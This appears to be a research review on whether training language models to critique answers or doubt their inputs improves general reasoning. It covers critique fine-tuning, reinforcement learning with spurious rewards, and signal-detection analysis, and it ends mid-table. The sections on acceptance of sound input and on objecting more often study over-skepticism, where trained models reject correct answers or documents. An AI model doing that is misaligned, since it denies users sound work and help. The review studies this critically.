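# Whether Training Language Models to Doubt and Critique Their Inputs Improves General Reasoning

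## What is being asked, and how transfer is measured

Large language models learn to reason mostly by producing answers. A smaller line of research also trains them to criticise proposed solutions, check and revise their own work, or question the documents and premises they are given. Such training might make a model better at tasks it was not trained on, including ordinary problems with nothing to criticise. It might also make the model reject sound input.

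Several of these studies share a school algebra problem. The pressure P of wind on a sail varies jointly as the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's speed V, so P = kAV³ for some constant k. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first set of numbers gives k = 1/256, the second then gives V³ = 2048, and the cube root of 2048 is about 12.7. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) includes a candidate solution that is correct until the last line, where it gives the cube root as 12. Beside it, as an example of the training data, is an assessment by a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher sensibly checks the answer by substituting 12 back into the formula, but it calculates (1728 × 4)/256 as 32 instead of 27, then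 declares the solution completely correct.

A model could usefully doubt three things here:

- **An answer put before it.** This is the 12 in the candidate solution. A written assessment of a proposed answer, saying whether it is right and where it goes wrong, is a critique.
- **Its own answer.** Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, sampled this problem 128 times from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Some 57.8% of the outputs gave 12.7 or 12.70. Others gave 12.8, 13, 10.95 or 4. Judging whether such an answer is correct is self-verification, and revising it is self-correction.
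- **The material supplied with the question.** The dataset's own answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly off, and a model that received that figure as a hint would do well to ignore it. A question can also contain a false premise (an untrue assumption built into its wording) or lack something it needs. Without the second sail's area the problem would have no answer, and the right response would be abstention, that is, declining to answer.

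### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model already trained on a large body of text trains further on chosen examples and learns to reproduce them. Each example usually pairs a question with a worked solution. Critique fine-tuning (CFT) uses the same training method, but the model sees a question with someone's solution and learns to reproduce a critique of that solution. With either method, the model learns whatever the target text contains, so it learns a teacher's false claim that 6912/256 is 32 along with the teacher's good advice to check an answer by substituting it back.

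Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no target text. The model writes its own outputs, and a program rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a match with an answer key. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, each output gets a reward (typically 1 or 0), and training makes the outputs above the group's average more likely and the ones below it less likely. The size of the push depends on each output's advantage:

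$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here r_i is the reward for output i, G is the number of outputs in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model tries the sail problem eight times and two answers match the key. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each matching answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each of the others roughly −0.6. If all eight match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Later variants adjust the details: Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every output earned the same reward. (Older algorithms used a second network to estimate the expected reward. The field calls that network a "critic", but it writes no critiques.)

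The same formula applies to judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the model a problem with one of its own solutions, ask whether the solution is correct, and reward the model when its verdict agrees with the checker. All of this relies on the checker being right. A strict checker with 12.8 as its answer key would reward the 6.3% of base-model outputs that gave 12.8 and penalise the much larger share that gave the better figure.

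### Task transfer and domain transfer

Task transfer is a gain on a different task in the same subject, as when a model trained only to judge solutions to mathematics problems then solves more of the problems itself. Domain transfer is a gain in a subject absent from the training data, such as logic puzzles after training on code. The distinction is partly a matter of judgement. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that RLVR on algorithmic tasks raised scores in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%, and counts this as transfer across domains, though a stricter reader might consider the subjects too closely related.

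Five benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- **MATH-500**: 500 competition-style mathematics problems with short, checkable answers.
- **AIME**: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest; each year's set (AIME24, AIME25) has only 30 questions.
- **GPQA-Diamond**: graduate-level science questions designed to resist a quick web search.
- **BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH)**: 23 difficult reasoning tasks, among them causal understanding and arithmetic with times and dates.
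- **IFEval**: requests with mechanically checkable instructions, such as a word limit; it tests obedience to instructions more than reasoning.

Many of the scores on these tests will look low to anyone who has used a recent AI system. They come from research models, mostly of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), not from the most capable models of late 2026. The effects may not carry over to stronger models. Wang, Nie and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their method to models that already reasoned well.

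Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measure domain transfer directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by SFT and by reinforcement learning, then tested both versions on mathematics, other reasoning tasks and tasks that need little reasoning. On IFEval, which is in the last group, the base model scored 69.2, the reinforcement-learning version 70.0, and an SFT version trained on long reasoning traces 42.3. Testing only on mathematics would have missed the SFT version's drop, because both trained versions improved there.

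Their summary figure, the Transferability Index, is the average relative gain on another group of tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. It can be misleading. On other reasoning tasks, an SFT model trained on shorter solutions has an index of +741.5 and the reinforcement-learning model only +79.6, even though the reinforcement-learning model did better on three of the four benchmarks in that group. The SFT model had gained little in mathematics, which makes the divisor small, and the base score on one planning benchmark was so low (10.7) that any real improvement becomes a very large percentage. Comparing raw scores with the base model's is less likely to mislead.

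Testing one base model is also not enough to measure transfer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave identical mathematics training to a Qwen model and to one from Google's Gemma family. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training length also affects transfer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that SFT on mathematical reasoning transfers poorly, but got a different result after training for longer.

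### What a fair comparison needs

Training a model to critique better doesn't necessarily make it better at solving problems. For example, putting 12 into the sail formula and getting 27 pounds proves the answer wrong but doesn't give the right one. The model must also find the faulty step and fix it without changing the correct steps. Revision helps only if the model detects errors accurately enough. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, found that their critique-trained model often failed to fix errors it had correctly identified in its own work, and sometimes added new ones.

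Solving and judging skills can also change independently. When Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, its accuracy at judging another model's solutions fell from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training it to judge raised that accuracy to 65.7%. A rise in judging accuracy therefore doesn't establish task transfer, which has to be tested by having the model solve new problems with no candidate solution in the prompt.

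Measuring transfer also requires testing the untrained base model with the same prompts and settings. Chen and colleagues' main comparison of solving scores includes only models trained to judge and models trained to solve, so it shows that the two kinds of training lead to similar scores but not how much either changed them. Measuring the base model carelessly is nearly as bad as leaving it out. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under common settings and found that many reported gains shrank or could not be distinguished from noise. An AIME paper has 30 questions, so one extra right answer is worth 3.3 points, and changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across the benchmarks the study examined. It recommends averaging at least ten runs. Wang, Nie and colleagues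 also compare their 7-billion-parameter model with the retested baseline, which reduces its average gain from 14.9 points to 10.0.

Even a solid gain over the base model does not establish what caused it, because almost any further training can help some models. In the clearest example, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the random tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the data nor the rewards contained information about correct mathematics, so the instruction presumably drew out behaviour the model already had. The effect of such training also depends on the model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500 but did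 little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or harmed it.

Genuine rewards can also produce shallow gains. Wang, Yang and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by RLVR on a single problem. For some training problems, they traced much of the improvement to the model learning the expected answer format. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one-problem training works only where the base model already suits the task. These gains are not worthless, but a critique-trained model that improves by ten points may have learned something about criticism, or may only have learned how to format its answers.

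The remedy is to train a control from the same base model, with the same questions and the same amount of training, but without the ingredient being tested. This is tricky for critiques because a critique tends to be longer than a solution and comes from a strong teacher, and either could explain the benefit. Wang, Yue and Chen therefore compared CFT with SFT on the same teacher's solutions to the same questions, and also ran CFT only on examples about as long as ordinary SFT data. In reinforcement learning, runs with the same number of training steps can require different amounts of computation. For example, Chen and colleagues' judging runs had to generate the solutions first and then the verdicts on them.

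*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on logical proofs improved a model on other tasks, then ran two controls with the same training budget, one using SFT on correct proofs and the other using reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness. The SFT model learned the proofs but did not improve on other tasks. The models trained with uninformative rewards stayed close to the base model even on the proofs. These controls showed that the correctness signal was necessary here, unlike in the coin-toss experiment.

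### Acceptance of sound input

Judging whether it helps to train a model to doubt its inputs requires measuring both the change in its performance on ordinary tasks and the change in how often it accepts input that deserves acceptance. Rejecting input that is true, relevant or well posed is over-skepticism, and a model can do this often and still be good at catching errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic judge, AceMath-7B-RM, that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. It would score 98% on a test made up entirely of wrong answers, and still about 79% on an equal mix of right and wrong ones.

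Test sets therefore need both sound and flawed items, with separate scores for each. When a model revises its answers, evaluators should likewise count wrong-to-correct and correct-to-wrong changes separately, because a net change of zero can mean that nothing happened or that the model broke as many answers as it fixed. For documents and hints, the goal is selective trust, which means using correct information, rejecting misleading information and ignoring irrelevant information. Balanced training data can help. Chen and colleagues train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a model that rejects everything gets only half the available reward.

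Wang, Yue and Chen report that their critique-trained model made both kinds of mistake on one children's problem, which asks how many ways a girl can pair a bowl with a glass if she has four of each, in the same four colours. In one case, the model checked its answer of 1 and accepted it. In another, it correctly answered 16 and, on checking, agreed that four times four is sixteen, but still marked its solution incorrect.

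## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

Training a model to doubt could change it in at least four ways, and each would produce different results. If solving a problem involves checking, a model that learns to check better should also solve problems better. The training might instead only bring out ability the model already had, teach it to imitate the prose of the stronger model that wrote the critiques, or make it object more often. Several of these effects could occur in the same model.

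### Checking as part of solving

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, someone who has forgotten how to rearrange the sail formula for V can still use a calculator to check whether 12 is correct. If the same is true for language models, a model's judgement is better than its first attempts, and training could use that judgement to improve them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. A generator f gives each response y to a prompt x some probability f(y | x), and J(f) is its expected score, which in mathematics is just its accuracy. A verifier g scores each response, and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for responses above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Reweighting the responses produces a new distribution, and the gap is the difference in expected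 score:

$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\cdot w(\hat u_g(x,y)), \qquad \text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

The gap is how much accuracy improves if one keeps only the answers the verifier accepts. On the sail problem, the small Qwen model answered correctly 57.8% of the time. Suppose that, as its own verifier, it accepted 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 73.3% of the accepted answers would be right, a gap of 15.5 points. The gap would be zero if it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, whatever that rate was, and negative if it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement (here 15.5 out of 42.2 points, or 37%), because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

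In one study, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families generated 128 responses per problem and then scored their own responses. The relative gap, which measures how much a model's answers improve when filtered by its own scores, grew steadily with pre-training compute in mathematics, provided the models reasoned before scoring. The smallest models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every verification method, so filtering did not help or made their answers worse.

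The task made a large difference too. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% correctly. This is unsurprising, since a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. The sudoku results were stranger, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in, yet only models of 70 billion parameters or more had a substantial gap on 4-by-4 puzzles. Filtering added 17.0 points to Qwen-2 72B's accuracy of 8.8%, but it didn't improve the 7-billion-parameter version. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pre-training data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

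Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate the trivia result. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tracked when each model could state a fact and when it could recognise one. Recognition came first in every model family, but the gap usually closed as the models learned to state the facts too. Facts that appear very often or hardly ever in a model's training data would therefore show little gap. They then trained the models on changed answers. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify answers they accepted both the new one and the old one, so they could recognise the true answer without being able to criticise the false one.

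*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers harder material, using 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematically trained annotators marked each of the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Each model then marked its own solutions. For each solution, the researchers compared the share of steps the model had got right (the solve rate) with the share it had marked correctly (the verification rate). The verification rate was consistently higher, with the order reversed on only a few problems.

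This is weaker evidence that verification is easy than it looks. A verifier that calls every step correct will be right about the steps that are correct, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. A verifier scores lower than that only if it rejects more correct steps than incorrect ones. Many of the 29 verifiers in the study approved almost everything. The better verifiers also tended to be better at solving math problems, which fits a shared skill, but Pandit and colleagues take this to suggest that a model must be able to solve a problem in order to check a solution. The case for training models to doubt relies on the reverse, that learning to check improves solving.

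A positive gap doesn't guarantee transfer either. In Song and colleagues' scheme, the verifier chooses what the model trains on, but the model still trains on solutions. Training on verdicts helps with solving only if judging and solving share something inside the model. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer each question in turn, with each model seeing the earlier answers. They too trained each model on its own answers, making larger updates when an answer did little to predict the final one. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points and the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%. A model can apparently use up its gap to become a better solver, but this experiment didn't train any model to judge.

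The strongest evidence against a shared skill would be a large improvement in judging with no improvement in unaided solving, relative to a suitable control. Chen and colleagues found that training a model to solve problems can make it worse at judging, so gains in solving do not always carry over to judging. If the explanation is right, gains should be larger in mathematics than in trivia, and almost absent in models too small to have a gap. Equal gains everywhere would suggest some other cause, such as better formatting.

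### Sharpening and its limits

There is an obvious objection to a model improving by its own judgement, which is that it learns nothing it didn't already know. Information theory has a result to this effect, the data-processing inequality: processing data cannot create information about its source. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, reply that the information may be present but hard to get out. Finding a model's most likely complete response is computationally intractable in the worst case, whereas calculating how likely it considers a given response is easy. Training can do the search in advance, so that the model gives directly the response it would otherwise have found only by sampling many times. They call this sharpening:

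$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x;\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π_base is the original model, π̂ is the sharpened one, and r_self is any score the original model can give its own responses. This score could be a verdict the model writes, but Huang and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole response in their proofs.

How much sampling this takes depends on how often the base model already produces its best-scoring response y*, which they summarise as coverage:

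$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the model produces that response once in 20 attempts on every prompt, the coefficient is 20, and if once in a million, it is a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their likelihoods needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. (Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can do better for some classes of model.)

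In their experiments, taking the most likely of 50 sampled responses beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. It often, but not always, beat greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one) at every step. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on responses chosen this way raised its accuracy over greedy decoding by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on school mathematics. In some failures, the most likely response was short and skipped the reasoning.

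Sharpening moves a model towards answers it rates highly, which may be wrong. When Song and colleagues repeated self-training on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance of finding at least one right answer in a large batch of samples also fell, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. Steady improvement over many rounds without outside information would be evidence against the sharpening account, as would success on problems whose correct answers the base model almost never samples. The limit is less strict for training that uses an answer key or a teacher's critiques, because these add outside information.

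### Bringing out what is already there

An answer key can also be present without contributing much. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR several times with the same data and settings, changing only what earned a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Which responses earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
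| Majority vote | Those that match the base model's commonest answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Unlike the random rewards, the incorrect rewards are not pure noise, because many wrong answers are close to the right one and the model must still produce an answer in readable form. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the spurious rewards, while correct rewards improved the OLMo models.

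Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before any of this training, the model did so in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers with code were right much more often than those without. Every spurious reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, whereas the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Code didn't explain all of the gains, however. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, format rewards stopped helping, but incorrect rewards still helped on MATH-500.

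Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of random rewards to reinforce a model's existing habits to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 108%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so the changes should cancel out, but clipping restricts them unevenly and leaves a slight drift towards whatever the model already preferred. With clipping switched off, whether a run improved or got worse depended on chance.

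Others dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's rate on a newer benchmark was zero. On freshly generated arithmetic, the paper found that only correct rewards gave steady gains. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. It also reports training two checkpoints of OLMo-2, from just before and just after the start of a late phase of pre-training on better data, on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more, averaging 4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of responses and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. The best single runs did far better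 than these averages, and one reached 80.0%. The 68.5% that OLMo-2 reached with random tokens was also the best of 32 runs. *Mirage or Method?* adds that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two reasoning tasks, even though that model almost never wrote code. Gupta and Joshi reviewed the dispute in 2026 and consider it unresolved.

Whichever mechanism is right, critique training could work in the same way. A few thousand critiques might prompt a model to write out its steps or check its arithmetic, which it could already do, and the accuracy of the critiques would hardly matter. In that case, critiques with shuffled verdicts should help about as much as critiques with true ones, the benefit should vary widely between base models, and the trained model should solve few problems that the base model couldn't solve given many attempts. A clear advantage for true verdicts over shuffled ones,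 across several model families and on new problems, would be evidence against this explanation. *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward baselines as a routine control, and a similar control is easy to apply to critiques.

There is some evidence that correct feedback can do more than bring out existing habits. On AIME25, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, or at most slightly more than one question in 30. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose at first and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The earlier experiment on logical proofs also supports this view, since uninformative rewards barely changed those models' performance.

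### Imitating a stronger teacher

Critiques usually come from a stronger model, and a student model could learn from their prose even when their verdicts are wrong. For example, the sail critique contains a sensible check but a false conclusion.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested something close to this with ordinary solutions. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write many solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the right solutions, the wrong ones, or correct solutions written by people. On competition mathematics, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on the human solutions, 19% on the 27B model's wrong ones and 23% on its right ones. On school mathematics, the wrong solutions did slightly better than the right ones (40% against 38%) and much better than the human ones (29%),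 although each set had only 594 examples. All these figures are the best score during a training run, which inflates the results for every condition.

Chandra and colleagues offer two reasons. One is that a solution with a wrong answer can consist mostly of good steps. They read ten of the teacher's solutions with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor faults. They also read ten with right answers and judged that four were fundamentally flawed and had reached the answer by luck. The other reason is that text by a related model resembles what the student would write itself, so it is easier to learn from. When the teacher merely paraphrased the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B's score rose from 17% to 20%. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma's score rose from 30% to 37%, its best result with any of the training sets.

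Correctness still mattered when the source was the same. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to hit a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on right solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. The researchers also had the teacher write thoroughly bad reasoning, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed it into the correct solutions. The student scored 18% when a quarter of the examples were bad, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were, below the 12% it scored before training. Students can evidently tolerate mistakes in otherwise sensible text but not reasoning that is bad throughout.

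An improvement from training on critiques rather than human-written solutions therefore proves little, since both the style and the teacher have changed. If imitation causes the improvement, training on critiques should do no better than training on the same teacher's solutions in the matched comparison described earlier, and reversing the critiques' verdicts without changing their reasoning should do little harm. A consistent advantage for critiques would count against imitation. So would transfer from reinforcement learning on a model's own verdicts, because it uses no teacher's text.

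### Objecting more often

The least flattering possibility is that the model hasn't become any better at telling good input from bad and has only become quicker to complain. Psychologists separate these two changes with signal detection theory, which they use for tasks such as spotting a faint light. Imagine that each input gives the model some internal impression of wrongness. Flawed inputs tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the model objects whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws and also produces more false alarms. Better discrimination means that the ranges overlap less. If both follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

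$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, the hit rate is the share of flawed inputs the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound inputs it flags.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are flawed. Before training it flags 50% of the flawed inputs and 5% of the sound ones. After training it flags 80% and 20%.

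| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed inputs flagged, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Sound inputs flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 180 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 905 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are justified | 53% | 31% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.65 | 1.68 |

Sensitivity (d′) has barely changed. With only 100 flawed inputs, each estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.15, so a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 is well within sampling error. Yet overall accuracy has fallen from 90.5% to 80%, and more than two-thirds of the objections are now mistaken.

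On an equal mix of flawed and sound inputs, the same change would raise accuracy from 72.5% to 80%, so a lower threshold for flagging flaws can look like better judgment even on a balanced test. With these rates, the trained model makes more correct decisions only when more than a third of inputs are flawed. When fewer are flawed, it could still be the better choice if missing a flaw does enough harm. If one input in ten is flawed, a missed flaw would have to do more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

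Real verifiers differ both in how well they distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones and in how readily they object. Pandit and colleagues publish two different averages of each verifier's accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, which together determine the separate rates. Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44% of the incorrect steps and wrongly rejected about 2.5% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.8. Llama-3.3-70B caught only 10%, with a d′ of 0.9, and GPT-5's d′ was 2.4. Llama therefore missed errors largely because it discriminated poorly, while Claude missed them partly because its threshold for objecting was high. If the normal curves are a fair description, Claude could have caught about 82% of the errors with the same discrimination, but it would also have rejected 18% of the correct steps. Training that changed only the threshold would have raised its balanced accuracy from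 71% to 82%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83%.

Sometimes a lower threshold for objecting is useful in itself. When Song and colleagues had models score their own solutions from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often, and keeping only the highest-scoring solutions widened the gap in accuracy between the solutions kept and the full set. Discarding some good solutions does little harm when there are 128 to choose from, but a user who supplies a single sound document has no replacement if the model rejects it.

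A shift in threshold also gives no reason to expect better answers to ordinary questions, except where the model applies its stricter standard to its own drafts, and there it can abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. A higher hit rate with an unchanged false-alarm rate, or a clear increase in d′ on a test with enough flawed and sound inputs, would be evidence that training did more than shift the threshold. Ideally, researchers would ask the model to grade its confidence and plot hits against false alarms at every threshold. Better discrimination would move the whole curve, whereas a model that had only become more critical would move to a different point on the old curve.

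## Supervised training on written critiques

The most direct way to teach a model to criticise is to train it to imitate written critiques. Wang, Yue and Chen proposed this method, critique fine-tuning, in 2025. It clearly helps some models with mathematics, but it is less clear whether it helps in other subjects, and it made one instruction-tuned model considerably worse.

### How critique fine-tuning works

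In symbols, critique fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ to make a teacher's critique c as probable as possible, given a question x and an answer y that may be wrong:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y,c)} \log P(c \mid x, y;\theta), \qquad \log P(c \mid x,y;\theta) = \sum_t \log P(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t};\theta)$$

The second expression splits the critique into tokens, so the model learns to predict each token from the question, the answer and the critique so far. Every token has the same weight. The verdict at the end of a critique, such as "Conclusion: wrong", is a handful of tokens out of perhaps several hundred, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the explanation.

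In one published example, the question is how mitosis helps to sustain life. The answer correctly says that mitosis makes new cells for growth and repair, but adds that it also makes eggs and sperm. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, accepts most of the answer, points out that eggs and sperm come from meiosis, and concludes that the answer is wrong. The flawed answer is only part of the prompt, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. After training, the model is tested on solving ordinary questions.

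Wang, Yue and Chen took their questions from WebInstruct, a dataset of questions and answers from educational and quiz websites. Other language models had extracted and cleaned up the answers. From this they built four training sets of 50,000 examples each: the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, GPT-4o's own answers, and GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers. They used the first three for ordinary SFT. GPT-4o's own answers are the matched control described earlier.

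### Results in mathematics

The researchers trained three base models with 7 billion parameters each and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks: MATH, Minerva-Math (undergraduate-level problems), GSM8K (school word problems), OlympiadBench, AIME24, and AMC23 (a 40-question contest easier than AIME24).

| Base model | Before training | Best SFT | CFT | CFT's lead | Lead without MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
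| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The last column excludes MATH because the researchers reported whichever checkpoint of each model scored best on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH test problems. Choosing a model by its score on a test inflates that score. Every method was selected this way, so the inflation affects the comparison between CFT and SFT less than the absolute scores, but without MATH the smallest lead shrinks to 2.1 points. Selection could still favour models that suit competition problems, which make up much of the rest of the average.

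SFT on the original answers was often harmful. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's average from 37.4 to 20.2, whereas training on critiques of the same answers raised it to 48.6. This makes sense because SFT teaches the model to reproduce bad answers and CFT doesn't. CFT's advantage therefore depends on how bad the answers are. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT beat SFT on the original answers by 22.0 points when the training data came from WebInstruct, but by only 5.9 when it came from NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset with better solutions. CFT scored 57.1 with WebInstruct and 53.2 with NuminaMath, so the gap narrowed mainly because SFT did better with NuminaMath.

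Several controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B test other explanations for its score of 57.1. Training on critiques of the model's own answers gave 55.1, so the source of the answers makes little difference. Training on critiques about as long as ordinary SFT examples gave 55.2, still well above the 50.4 from training on GPT-4o's solutions, so length isn't the main cause either.

The teacher matters more. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the average fell to 52.0, only 1.6 points above SFT on GPT-4o's solutions. Wang, Yue and Chen instead compare it with the 40.4 from SFT on verified answers, which makes the gain look large. A fair baseline would be SFT on GPT-4o-mini's own solutions, which they don't report. Some of the benefit could therefore come from imitating a stronger teacher, although the matched GPT-4o comparison suggests that imitation doesn't explain all of it.

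The critiques also contain errors. The researchers read 50 of them and found inaccuracies in about 20%, though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. In one, GPT-4o said a sound answer about random points on a high-dimensional sphere was on the right track but could be clearer, then marked it wrong. A model that copies critiques like this one learns to be too skeptical. GPT-4o probably also accepted some wrong answers, since it judged 56% of the original answers correct, while the paper elsewhere puts their error rate at over 50%.

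Training on critiques improved the model's first attempts but did not make it good at using criticism on its own work. With slightly random sampling, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.8 on MATH when it answered directly, 77.2 when it wrote a solution and a critique in one pass, and 77.9 when it could reject its answer and try again up to eight times.

### Science, business and other subjects

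Wang, Yue and Chen also tested the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B outside pure mathematics. Its score rose from 31.0 to 39.4 on GPQA, from 37.4 to 40.4 on TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem), and from 39.3 to 47.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They interpret these gains as a sign that critique training generalises.

But only about 65% of WebInstruct is mathematics. The rest includes business (10%), physics (8%), chemistry (4%) and the humanities (4%). The dataset covers many of the subjects in MMLU-Pro, so a gain on that benchmark is weak evidence of domain transfer as defined earlier. The paper also gives no scores on these three benchmarks for models trained by SFT on the same questions, so it is unclear whether the critiques or the questions caused the gains.

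Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) supply much of the missing comparison in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WebInstruct and, separately, on MetaMathQA, which contains only mathematics. The critiques came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, except in one run that reused Wang, Yue and Chen's GPT-4o data.

| Training data | TheoremQA | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
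|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 30.8 | 31.2 |
| WebInstruct answers | 22.1 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| WebInstruct critiques (GPT-4o) | 35.0 | 30.3 | 40.8 |
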